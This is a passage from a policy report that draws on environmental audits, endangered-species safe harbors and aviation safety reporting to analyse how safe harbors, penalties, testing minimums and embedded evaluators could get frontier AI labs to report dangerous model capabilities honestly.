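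Animal experiments are medicine's closest equivalent to capability tests, because the company learns of a possible danger before any patient does. The record on these experiments is less reassuring than Ma's 90%. Doctors inject gadodiamide to make MRI scans clearer. In 1993 its manufacturer wrote a report on mice that had developed systemic fibrosis, a scarring of tissue throughout the body, after receiving it. Attorneys discovered the report in 2010.

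Pesticide makers also test their products on animals, and some withheld studies of harm to the developing brain from European regulators. *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides* found that, for data from before 2021, the companies apparently risked no penalty beyond having to hand over the studies once somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many such studies remain in company files, so the rate of withholding can't be compared with the rate of late drug reports. The pesticide researchers favor continual monitoring of the companies and their laboratories, with criminal prosecution for those who withhold safety data on purpose, as the staff of a US congressional subcommittee recommended in 1976.

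## How polluters and landowners report on themselves

Drug companies that report harm on time avoid a penalty but earn no reward, whereas American environmental regulators reduce fines for companies that report their own violations. Thousands of companies have done so, mostly for paperwork violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who understated pollution until researchers changed who chose and paid them. Landowners are the closest parallel to a lab that fears takeover, because they can lose the use of their land if a protected species is found there. Some logged their forests early to keep protected birds from moving in.

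### What the EPA offers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run its Audit Policy since 1996. The revised version, *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), divides a civil fine into two parts. The economic benefit part recovers the money a company saved by breaking the law, and the gravity-based penalty punishes the company according to how serious the violation was. A company that meets nine conditions pays no gravity-based penalty, and one that meets all but the first pays a quarter of it.

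| Condition | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| 1. Systematic discovery | It found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system |
| 2. Voluntary discovery | No law, permit or settlement required the check that found it |
| 3. Prompt disclosure | It told the EPA in writing within 21 days, or sooner if another law says so |
| 4. Independent discovery | It came forward before an inspection, a lawsuit, a whistleblower's report or imminent discovery by officials |
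| 5. Correction | It fixed the violation within 60 days and remedied any harm |
| 6. Prevention | It agreed in writing to take steps against a recurrence |
| 7. No repeats | It had no similar violation at the same site within three years, or as part of a pattern across its sites within five |
| 8. No excluded violations | The violation caused no serious harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and broke no order or settlement |
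| 9. Cooperation | It gave the EPA the information needed to check the other conditions |

The EPA usually does not recommend criminal charges against a company that meets the last eight conditions and acts in good faith. Managers who knew about a violation, or deliberately avoided knowing, can still be prosecuted, and the Justice Department makes the final decision on charges. The EPA also promises not to use a company's audit report to start an investigation, which makes it safer for the company to look for violations.

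The 21 days begin when anyone working for the company knows enough to make a prudent person suspect a violation. A company that is unsure should disclose anyway and let officials decide. A similar rule for frontier labs would remove much of the ambiguity in "cannot rule out". The imaginary lab's deadline would start when one of its engineers saw the score of 66, regardless of how executives later interpreted it.

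The correction deadline is more flexible. A company that needs more than 60 days, perhaps to buy new equipment, can take longer if it notifies the EPA before the 60 days run out.

### Why the polluter still repays its gain

*Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) gives the example of a plant that fails to sample one of its waste streams for several months. Suppose that skipping the tests saved the plant $40,000 and the penalty based on the seriousness of the violation would be $200,000.

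| What the plant does | Gain repaid | Punishment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the violation in an audit and discloses it | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Finds it by chance and discloses it | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Stays silent and gets caught | $40,000 | $200,000 | $240,000 |

If only money matters, the plant should disclose an audit finding when its chance of getting caught is above 17%, which is $40,000 divided by $240,000. For a violation it found by accident, the threshold is 37.5%. Companies that audit themselves therefore have a reason to disclose a violation even when inspectors would probably miss it.

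If the EPA let the plant keep the $40,000, the plant could profit by skipping its tests on purpose and then confessing. The agency gives two reasons for recovering the money. Companies have more reason to comply on time if delay won't save them money, much as taxpayers expect to owe interest when they pay late. Recovering the gain also protects law-abiding companies from competitors who cut costs by breaking the law. The EPA may waive this part of the fine too if the gain is insignificant.

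For a frontier lab, the equivalent gain would be what it earned by selling a model before reporting what the model could do. That could be hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the fines in American state law. The gain would also be hard to calculate, since nobody knows how many customers would have bought the same model with stronger safeguards.

### The policy under the current administration

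The Audit Policy is still in force. EPA now takes most disclosures of civil violations through an online portal, which automatically processes the routine ones. In *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Pritzlaff (2025), then the acting head of EPA enforcement, instructed enforcement staff to promote self-reporting and voluntary audits so that companies "find and fix" their own problems.

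Companies have no legal right to the leniency because the policy is only guidance. The EPA reserves the right to depart from it in a particular case or to revise it without public notice. Some companies asked for a binding regulation, but the EPA refused in 2000 because a policy is easier to amend. *EPA’s “Compliance First” Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* (Roth, 2026) advises companies to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything, though it says the agency generally honors the policy. A plant that owes $240,000 may accept the risk that the EPA will depart from its policy, but a lab with $100 billion at stake would want a firmer promise.

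The administration has also made outside checks harder to impose. Under Pritzlaff's memo, EPA staff need approval from the head of enforcement before proposing a third-party audit as part of a settlement. *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries, Analysis Shows* (Aldhous, 2026) reported critics' fears that the agency's retreat would have lasting effects on public health. The retreat could also weaken self-reporting. If the plant in the example thinks its chance of getting caught has fallen to 10%, silence costs it $24,000 on average, less than the $40,000 it would pay if it reported and received a full pardon.

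### What companies confess to

By October 1999 about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations to the EPA at more than 2,700 facilities. By 2020 the total was nearly 28,000 facilities, according to EPA figures quoted in EHS Daily Advisor. Fewer than a dozen times over that period, the EPA denied leniency because a violation involved serious harm or danger. One of those violations forced the surrounding community to evacuate, and another involved an employee's death.

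The small number of denials could mean that the EPA is generous, but it probably also means that companies seldom use the policy to disclose serious violations. In a study described by Stafford, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations that companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with those that regulators detected. Failures to file reports or keep records made up more than 90% of the disclosures. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* likewise found that companies tended to use the policy more for violations of reporting rules than for illegal emissions or permit violations.

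The way the discount works explains part of this. A company that forgot to file a form saved almost nothing, so nearly the whole fine is punishment and the EPA waives it. A company that never installed a $5 million filter may still owe most of that money after the EPA waives the punitive part of its fine. Audits may also be better at finding missing forms than hidden leaks. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested that companies might disclose minor violations as "red herrings" to discourage inspections or distract officials from something worse. A lab could do the same by reporting many small incidents and leaving out the one test result that officials would act on. A large number of self-reports is therefore poor evidence of candor unless someone can compare them with what the company knew.

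### What prompts a confession

Most companies that confess seem to do it because they expect to be caught. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Legal immunity for disclosed violations also made disclosure more likely. Stafford found that hazardous waste facilities with frequent inspections disclosed more than those with rare ones. In a 1995 survey that the EPA cites, more than 90% of the companies that audited themselves said that one reason was to find and correct violations before government inspectors found them.

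*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* reached a different conclusion. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that hadn't used it but whose violations were discovered in the same period. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy. But inspections are a common way to discover violations, so the comparison group may have faced unusually many of them, which would hide a real effect of inspections on use of the policy. The studies that found an effect are more convincing, though none of them assigned inspections at random.

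*Virtue or Else*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on later work by Short and Toffel, concludes that monitoring by regulators does more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves. This fits the earlier calculation, in which labs had less reason to stay silent when discovery was more likely, but more reason when reports drew a harsher response. Jeffrey Kessler's threat to punish developers who skip voluntary review would carry more weight if officials could see which labs had something to report.

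### What happens after a company confesses

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that voluntarily disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators responded by moving enforcement resources to other companies. On this evidence, regulators were justified in going easier on companies that reported themselves.

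An earlier version of the research, Toffel and Short's 2008 working paper, suggests a limit. Among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, those that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinized them less. But the evidence for both effects came from facilities that already had clean records. Facilities with bad records that confessed did not improve significantly, and regulators didn't significantly reduce their scrutiny of them. The working paper treats confession as a signal, which is useful only if sending it burdens a bad company more than a good one. Joining a voluntary program that has no requirements is a weak signal because any company can do it, but admitting a violation to a regulator is burdensome enough to mean something.

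Stafford also found that facilities that confessed were less likely to be inspected afterward. In her data, however, facilities with poor records benefited more than those with good ones. This could be because regulators tend to sort companies into a trusted group and a targeted group. Trusted facilities already get few inspections, so they have little to gain, while confessing may help a facility leave the targeted group. The two studies also covered different laws, and officials who enforce hazardous waste rules may respond to confessions differently from those who enforce air pollution rules. Stafford warns that facilities may be able to use disclosures strategically to reduce future enforcement.

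Auditing alone may not achieve much. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011), in *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-term Compliance*, studied manufacturers in Michigan and found that auditing had no significant long-run effect on compliance or the chance of an inspection. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to audit themselves. The same pattern among frontier labs would be a serious problem, because the labs that most needed auditing would be the least likely to do it.

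The comparison with labs fails because the EPA reduces the punishment for a violation that a company can correct, whereas a lab that discovers a dangerous capability may not have violated anything. Officials who suspended its model would say that they were preventing harm, not punishing the lab. The policy's conditions would also exclude many of the reports that matter most. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen might well count as an imminent and substantial danger under the eighth condition, and the lab might be unable to correct the problem in 60 days. If a new law required the test, the second condition would rule out leniency for whatever the test found.

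### States that keep audits secret

Some states offer companies more protection than the EPA does. An audit privilege lets a company keep its audit report secret from regulators and from people who sue it. An immunity law exempts a company from penalties for violations it finds in an audit and discloses. Roth reports that Mississippi and Colorado have laws granting both privileges and penalty reductions, while Alabama offers companies no protection. Mondaq's *EPA's Compliance First Directive Creates Pathway for Preemption of Citizen Suits* gives the example of Texas, where companies that meet the conditions of the state's Audit Act are immune from administrative and civil penalties under state environmental, health and safety rules.

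The EPA has long opposed both kinds of law. In its 2000 policy, the agency argues that a privilege hides evidence of what caused a violation, how much harm it did and how to prevent a recurrence. People living near a plant may need that information as much as prosecutors do. Federal law requires states that run federal programs to impose penalties that match the seriousness of a violation, and immunity prevents them from doing so. The agency considers both protections unnecessary because its own policy rewards companies for auditing without granting them secrecy, and lets officials act when a violation is serious. As of 2000, every federal court that had considered a privilege for environmental audits in a government investigation had refused to recognize one.

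The evidence supports only part of this objection. Guerrero and Innes compared industries across the states from 1989 to 2003 to see how the different laws affected toxic pollution and government inspections. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both, apparently because they encouraged companies to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased both, because companies that expected forgiveness had less reason to prevent pollution. For example, a plant might pay $50,000 for a better valve if a leak would bring a $500,000 fine, but not if it could avoid the fine by finding and reporting the leak itself. States that pass such laws differ from others in many ways, so the comparison cannot fully isolate the laws' effect.

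The finding on privilege suggests that keeping audits secret doesn't always harm the public. A plant that finds a leak in a secret audit can repair it, and the neighbors breathe cleaner air even if they never hear about it. A lab could likewise respond to a secret test by adding safeguards. But the government may also need to warn hospitals or get software companies to fix a flaw before attackers find it, and it can't do that if the result stays inside the lab. A privilege could therefore lead labs to detect more dangerous capabilities while letting them legally withhold what they find. Immunity from fines would do little to reassure a lab whose main fear is exclusion.

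### Auditors who worked for the plants they measured

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own outside auditors. In Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute must send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit by an outside firm. Under the usual system, the plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose the client. Reporting a reading just under the limit would probably get the auditor hired again.

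Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of the plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed the auditors' incentives in several ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop for a friendly one.
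- A central fund paid every auditor a fixed fee, whatever the audit found.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine soot and dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down whatever number would satisfy the regulator.

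Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was over the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system. Since these were the same people with the same instruments, the difference must have come from their incentives.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. If pollution readings followed a bell curve, that would move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The most heavily polluting plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violators.

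The regulator could close a plant, so an honest audit could have consequences as serious as exclusion. The trial got more honest reports without softening those penalties, because the auditors no longer depended on the plants for their income. Reports can therefore become more honest without leniency, which may not be the best approach when the regulator can send someone else to look. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment or repeat measurements would achieve without the other.

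Some of this would transfer to AI labs, which often choose and pay their outside evaluators, but the repeat measurements would be much harder to copy. Competent engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but one competent team can score a model at 48 and another can score it at 66 because it allowed more attempts or wrote better prompts. A lower score would therefore not prove that an evaluator had skewed the result to please the lab. Random assignment would also be less useful with a handful of labs and few qualified evaluators, since each evaluator would soon work for the same lab again. Evaluators can also test only the models a lab provides, whereas an auditor in Gujarat could walk up to a chimney.

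### Landowners who cut down their trees

Polluters who confess risk a fine, while landowners who find an endangered animal can lose the use of their property. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 prohibits harming a protected animal, and federal rules have long treated destroying its habitat as harm if this kills or injures the animal. The Supreme Court upheld that reading in 1995, but in April 2025 the federal wildlife agencies proposed abandoning it. Owners keep their land but usually aren't compensated for the timber they can't cut or the houses they can't build. In this report's terms, the restrictions are closer to exclusion than to takeover, though the difference may be small for an owner whose whole investment is in the trees.

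The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in the pine forests of the American Southeast and digs its nest holes in old living pines. A landowner who cuts the trees while they are young can be fairly sure that the bird will never settle there. Cutting them is legal as long as no woodpeckers are using them.

Suppose an owner's pines are worth $200,000 today, and waiting another ten years would raise that to $230,000 in today's money. If woodpeckers arrive first, the owner can cut only $30,000 worth. With a 5% chance of woodpeckers, waiting is worth $220,000 on average, so the owner waits. If a colony on the next farm raises the chance to 25%, waiting is worth only $180,000, so even an owner who has nothing against woodpeckers would make more by cutting now.

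*Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael, 2003) tested this prediction with data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to log it and the younger the trees were at harvest. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang, 2004) found that owners who knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile of their land were 25% more likely to cut their trees than other owners.

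The law may not be the reason owners logged more plots near woodpeckers, since the birds and loggers both like mature pines. But this shared preference would not explain why owners near the birds cut their trees younger.

List, Margolis and Osgood found similar evidence in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (2006), which examined land near Tucson, Arizona, that the government was considering as protected habitat for a small owl. Their preferred estimate was that owners developed this land about a year earlier than they otherwise would have. The land also lost value when the government published its habitat map, so buyers apparently expected the restrictions to be costly.

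The most relevant evidence for AI labs comes from a survey of people who owned land where Preble's meadow jumping mouse might live, conducted after the government had listed the mouse as threatened. *Landowners' Responses to an Endangered Species Act Listing and Implications for Encouraging Conservation* (Brook, Zint and De Young, 2003) reports that most respondents had refused, or would refuse, to let biologists survey their land for the mouse. Some owners had improved their land for the mouse, but others had made theirs less suitable, and the two groups roughly canceled each other out. The owners who refused a survey were choosing under-detection, since they prevented a finding from being made instead of hiding one.

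These studies come closer than any of the evidence on drugs or pollution to showing that people avoid discoveries because they fear losing control of their property. But logging is a weaker parallel with labs' behavior than refusing a survey is. An owner who fells old pines destroys what the law protects, whereas a lab that removed a dangerous capability from its model to avoid regulation would be doing what officials want. A lab would do harm if it kept the capability but avoided discovering it, for example by testing the model weakly, which is more like refusing a survey. Even that parallel is imperfect, because a landowner who just wants to sell timber loses little by refusing a survey, while a lab needs to know what its model can do in order to sell it. Labs therefore have a reason to test commercially useful skills such as programming, and therefore hacking, but less reason to test for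 the ability to help make biological weapons.

The evidence is also much easier to collect for forests than for labs. Researchers can see which plots an owner has logged and estimate the age of the trees, but a lab that skips a test leaves nothing comparable to measure.

### Safe Harbor Agreements

Wildlife officials responded to the landowners' fear by promising not to add restrictions. They first made this promise in Safe Harbor Agreements, which began in 1995 for the red-cockaded woodpecker in the Sandhills region of North Carolina. The federal wildlife agencies adopted a national policy on the agreements in 1999. Since 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has offered the same kind of promise under a new name, the conservation benefit agreement.

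An agreement starts with a baseline, which is the number of protected animals or the amount of habitat on the land when the owner signs. The owner agrees to help the species, for example by letting pines grow older or burning the undergrowth. In return, the government promises in a permit not to add restrictions if more animals arrive. Suppose a farm has two woodpecker colonies when its owner signs, and three more arrive over the next ten years. The owner must keep protecting the original two, but may log the trees that the other three live in when the agreement ends.

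This removes the reason to cut early without weakening existing protections. In the timber example, the owner with a 25% chance of woodpeckers could wait ten years and still sell the trees for $230,000 in today's money, because the birds' arrival would no longer affect the sale. The public might lose the new colonies when the agreement ends, but without the agreement they would probably never have existed.

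The evidence that the agreements work is encouraging but much weaker than the evidence for the problem. The number of woodpecker family groups has grown from about 1,500 in the 1970s to about 7,800, and in October 2024 the Fish and Wildlife Service changed the bird's status from endangered to threatened, a less serious category. Private owners have enrolled large areas of forest. But many of the birds live on federal land, where biologists have drilled artificial nest holes and managers regularly burn the undergrowth, so the agreements can explain only part of the growth. Owners also choose whether to join, and those who do may be those who would have kept their old pines anyway. A convincing test would compare logging by owners who joined with logging by similar owners who had no chance to.

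The baseline also limits whom the promise can help. An owner who suspects that the land already has woodpeckers gains little from an agreement, because it starts with a count and the birds counted stay protected. A frontier lab that already suspects its model has crossed a threshold would also gain little. The promise would help a lab more if it had not yet tested its model, because an unwelcome result would then do it less harm.

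Governments would find it much harder to make this promise to labs. When an owner logs the trees of a colony that arrived under an agreement, the public is no worse off than before the agreement. But if a government promised to leave a lab alone whatever its next model could do, the public could face a danger that did not exist when the government made the promise.

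## Safe harbors for capability reports

A safe harbor is a rule that protects those who report in good faith from specified consequences, on stated conditions. A government can use one to promise a lab better treatment for reporting a dangerous model, though it can't sensibly promise to ignore the model. Most safe harbors that AI researchers have proposed protect outsiders who test models. Two bills in Congress would also give labs some protection, but neither would clearly have prevented the suspension of Fable 5.

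### Whom the existing proposals would protect

Outside researchers and labs need protection from different people. A researcher who tries to get a public chatbot to explain how to make nerve gas may be breaking the lab's terms of use, and the lab could close the researcher's account or sue. A lab that runs the same test on its own model worries instead about what officials and plaintiffs will do with the result.

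In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbors for third-party evaluators, so that the public could learn more than labs choose to disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. Auditors would qualify only if they followed established best practices, and the protection could not leave a gap in liability. The proposal addresses labs as well as policymakers, since a lab can promise, without any new law, not to sue or ban a researcher.

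These protections would help outsiders find what a lab missed or hid. In the earlier calculation, they would raise the chance of discovery but would not reduce what the lab loses by reporting honestly.

Proposals to shield the labs themselves are less developed. In September 2026, GovAI recommended piloting safe harbors to encourage "candid, early reporting", along with independent investigations of serious incidents and rules requiring labs to preserve certain data. A lab that came forward would therefore still have to let outsiders check its account. The recommendations concern incidents and near misses, so such a pilot might not cover a worrying test score.

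*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting labs from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it suggests that labs pay a deposit before joining and get it back in installments if they participate in good faith. A lab that deposited $500 million might recover $100 million a year for five years, and would lose the rest if it stopped cooperating.

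An older proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), focused on getting reports to the right people. It borrowed from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a flaw usually gives the software's maker time to fix it before publishing. Labs, researchers and other "finders" would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a government coordinator, who would pass the important reports to agencies that could prepare a defense before the news became public. O'Brien and colleagues warned that if definitions were vague, labs afraid of penalties for not reporting might send the coordinator too many trivial reports, while labs afraid that a report would fall outside a safe harbor might send nothing.

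### Limits on how officials may use a report

American cybersecurity law already restricts what officials can do with companies' reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers companies that voluntarily share signs of an attack, such as the address of a hostile server, with the government or each other. It bars lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules, and it stops regulators from using the information against a company's lawful activities. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure will require companies to report major hacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But it keeps those reports out of court and generally prevents officials from regulating a company on the basis of its report alone.

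Neither law currently offers dependable protection. The 2015 law's ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since alternated between letting it lapse and renewing it briefly. It is due to expire again on December 11, 2026 (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). The House version of the annual defense bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security committee, wants a provision on free speech in return for a long renewal. The 2022 law's reporting duties can't begin until officials finish the detailed rule. They expected to finish it in September, but Bright Defense's *CISA Advances CIRCIA Reporting Rule Toward 2026 Deadline* (2026) described it as unfinished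 on September 21.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would apply similar limits to AI. The text is dated June 23, 11 days after the Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's models. A lab would have to tell the department within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a covered model had a listed capability. The list includes materially helping with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. It also includes certain misbehavior, and near misses that only luck prevented from becoming serious. Although its title mentions only incidents, the bill would also require labs to report capabilities, and a biology score of 66 could trigger that duty before anything had gone wrong.

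In return, nobody could use the report as evidence against the lab in a civil, criminal or administrative case. The same protection would cover material the lab created solely to prepare the report. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the lab or bring an enforcement action, and the public could not obtain it through a records request.

Moran's bill would shield a lab from fines and lawsuits, but it would do very little for a lab that worries more about exclusion. Its exceptions would let every agency use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department gave a national security risk as its reason for the June suspension, so it could probably issue the same order based on a protected report.

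A more useful limit would allow measures that protect the public but bar retaliation against the lab. Officials could use a report to restrict the model it described, but not to cancel unrelated contracts, restrict the lab's other models, or refuse visas to its staff. One test would be whether the measure would still make sense if someone other than the lab had discovered the capability.

### A recipient that can't punish

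Pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power over their licenses. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction, descends through another plane's altitude, and reports it to NASA within ten days. NASA's analysts record what happened, then return the strip of the form with the pilot's name and keep no copy. If the FAA finds the mistake in its own radar records, it can still rule that the pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty if the pilot produces the strip. TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines* lists the exclusions as crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. According to TinyFish's *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, the system has received more than a million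 reports and has never exposed a reporter's identity.

Those numbers show that people will report their own errors when they trust the recipient, but they don't measure how many errors go unreported or how much of the candor is due to NASA's independence rather than the waiver.

Labs would be much harder than pilots to protect through anonymity. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier labs, and a description of an unusually capable model could identify its maker. A pilot's mistake is also over by the time the report arrives, while a dangerous model may still be running. An AI reporting office would therefore need permission to pass on warnings. It could tell vaccine developers what kind of pathogen to prepare for without naming the lab, and give the name to enforcement officials only if someone had to restrict the model.

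Current US plans mostly combine the two jobs. Moran's bill would send reports to the Commerce Department, which would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee heads within 48 hours if a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would also have one part of Commerce receive reports and the department's head order suspensions. The White House has a similar problem because Emil Michael, whom Hoefer identifies as the designer of its new reporting process, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon while the Pentagon was excluding the company.

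In 2024, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed sending AI incident reports to an independent external body and having a safety board investigate the significant ones. The labs' industry association, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), argues that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them serve different purposes and need different mechanisms. Its members would benefit from less contact with enforcement officials, but the aviation record supports the argument.

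Private groups can receive capability reports, but they can't waive a government's penalties. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement under which labs including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI can share information about "capabilities of concern" with one another, though it is unclear how they use it. More than 120 organizations back a plan called SAFE for reporting incidents with AI agents to an alliance. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom*, written from a pilot's point of view, suggests a sensible default for any recipient, which is to keep reports confidential and publish the lessons. The reporting company could correct errors but would not decide alone what was safe to publish.

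### A testing minimum and routine reports

A safe harbor for reports doesn't help when a lab has avoided finding anything to report. Moran's bill sets no minimum for testing. A lab that never tested a model's knowledge of virology might neither know nor reasonably believe that the model was dangerous, in which case it would not have to report anything.

A minimum could require testers to remove the safeguards, let the model reason at length, and make at least ten attempts at each question. The lab would also have to log every run, including runs it later decided to ignore. In the virology example, the lab could no longer stop at 48. The details would need frequent revision, so a technical body rather than Congress should set them.

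Routine reporting would make each report less conspicuous. If every lab files on the same day each quarter, filing doesn't by itself suggest that a lab has found something dangerous, and missing biology results are easy to notice. Arnold and Llerena add that periodic reports reduce the temptation to rush an assessment before a launch. Labs could also combine and anonymize some reports, so that the government could gather information without punishing the labs that looked hardest for dangerous capabilities.

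A quarterly schedule is too slow for an emergency, because a lab that got an alarming result the day after filing could wait three months to report it. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send a summary of risks from internal use at least every three months, unless officials agreed to another schedule, and would require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. But the 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents, so a lab could still wait until the next summary to report a high test score.

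### A ladder of responses, with compensation

In June 2026 the Commerce Department went from a phone call to a worldwide shutdown in a day, and it later reserved the right to reimpose the controls without defining when it would. If the government published a schedule of escalating responses, labs would know in advance what it would do, in what order, and for how long.

The FRONTIER Act contains many elements of a safe harbor. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model for 45 days after making a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The lab would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent to allow this. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. The lab could demand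 a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

Time limits strongly affect the incentive to report. In the earlier calculation, reporting cost a lab $5 billion on average, from a 5% chance of losing $100 billion, and silence cost $3 billion. Suppose the lab has $40 billion in annual sales and the ladder limits the response to an honest report to a 45-day suspension. A suspension would cost the lab about $4.9 billion in sales, so reporting is cheaper than silence if the chance of suspension is below about 61%. If a 90-day order always followed the suspension, the total loss would be $14.8 billion and the break-even chance would fall to 20%. Both break-even chances would be lower if some customers left for good.

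Compensation could further reduce a lab's incentive to stay silent. Farmers face a similar decision when they suspect bird flu, because officials will destroy the flock if they report it. The US Department of Agriculture pays for birds it orders destroyed but not for birds that have already died of the disease, so farmers who report early are paid for more of their birds. If the government paid a lab half of the sales it lost in a 45-day suspension, the lab would lose about $2.5 billion. It would then do better to report even if suspension were certain.

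Fully compensating labs for losses that follow a capability report would be a mistake, because taxpayers would then be insuring labs against the consequences of building dangerous models. Even covering half would be politically difficult. A fund built from labs' deposits, like those suggested in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, could pay part of the compensation. Setting the formula beforehand matters as much as the amount, because a lab that expects years of litigation over its losses won't count on the money.

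### What concealment should cost

The penalties in the two bills are larger than those in state law but still too small to close the $2 billion gap. Moran's bill allows up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation, and the FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million a day for reporting violations. Under Moran's bill, a lab that hid a result for a year could owe $730 million. If the chance of discovery is 30%, that adds $219 million to the expected cost of silence. The lab would have to hide the result for more than nine years before the fine reached the $6.7 billion needed to close the gap.

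A penalty of one day's company sales for each day of delay would grow much faster, passing $6.7 billion in about two months for the lab with $40 billion in annual sales. Because the penalty is based on the whole company's sales, it would also cover a model that only employees use, which earns nothing directly. A heavy penalty for hiding results gives a lab more reason to avoid testing, so it has to come with the testing minimum.

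### Embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

Most of these incentives depend on whether someone outside the lab can discover the truth. The FAA can check its radar, but for a model that never leaves the lab, the closest equivalent is an outsider with access to the lab's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators who work inside a developer and have employee-like access to its systems, documents and staff. Inspectors already work this way in banks and nuclear plants.

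The early assessments were narrow. After the Hugging Face breach, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site at OpenAI but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

The labs have since widened access while keeping some control over publication. In *An update on independent evaluators*, from October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A lab needs some right to redact, because a full account of a biology test could help an attacker. Charnock, Williams and colleagues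 would let evaluators keep editorial control and state when a redaction matters to the conclusions. They also want evaluators to publish at least quarterly and take unresolved concerns to the lab's board, and eventually to a government body.

Because of that last step, any document a lab shows an evaluator could end up with officials, so a lab that fears the government might narrow the evaluator's access. Limits on use should therefore cover evaluators' findings as well as labs' reports. The Gujarat trial also suggests that someone other than the lab should choose and pay the evaluators. The same applies to the outside auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord.

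The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers, roughly five companies, to hire a licensed verifier with access to unredacted records. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, even if the lab declined to report it.

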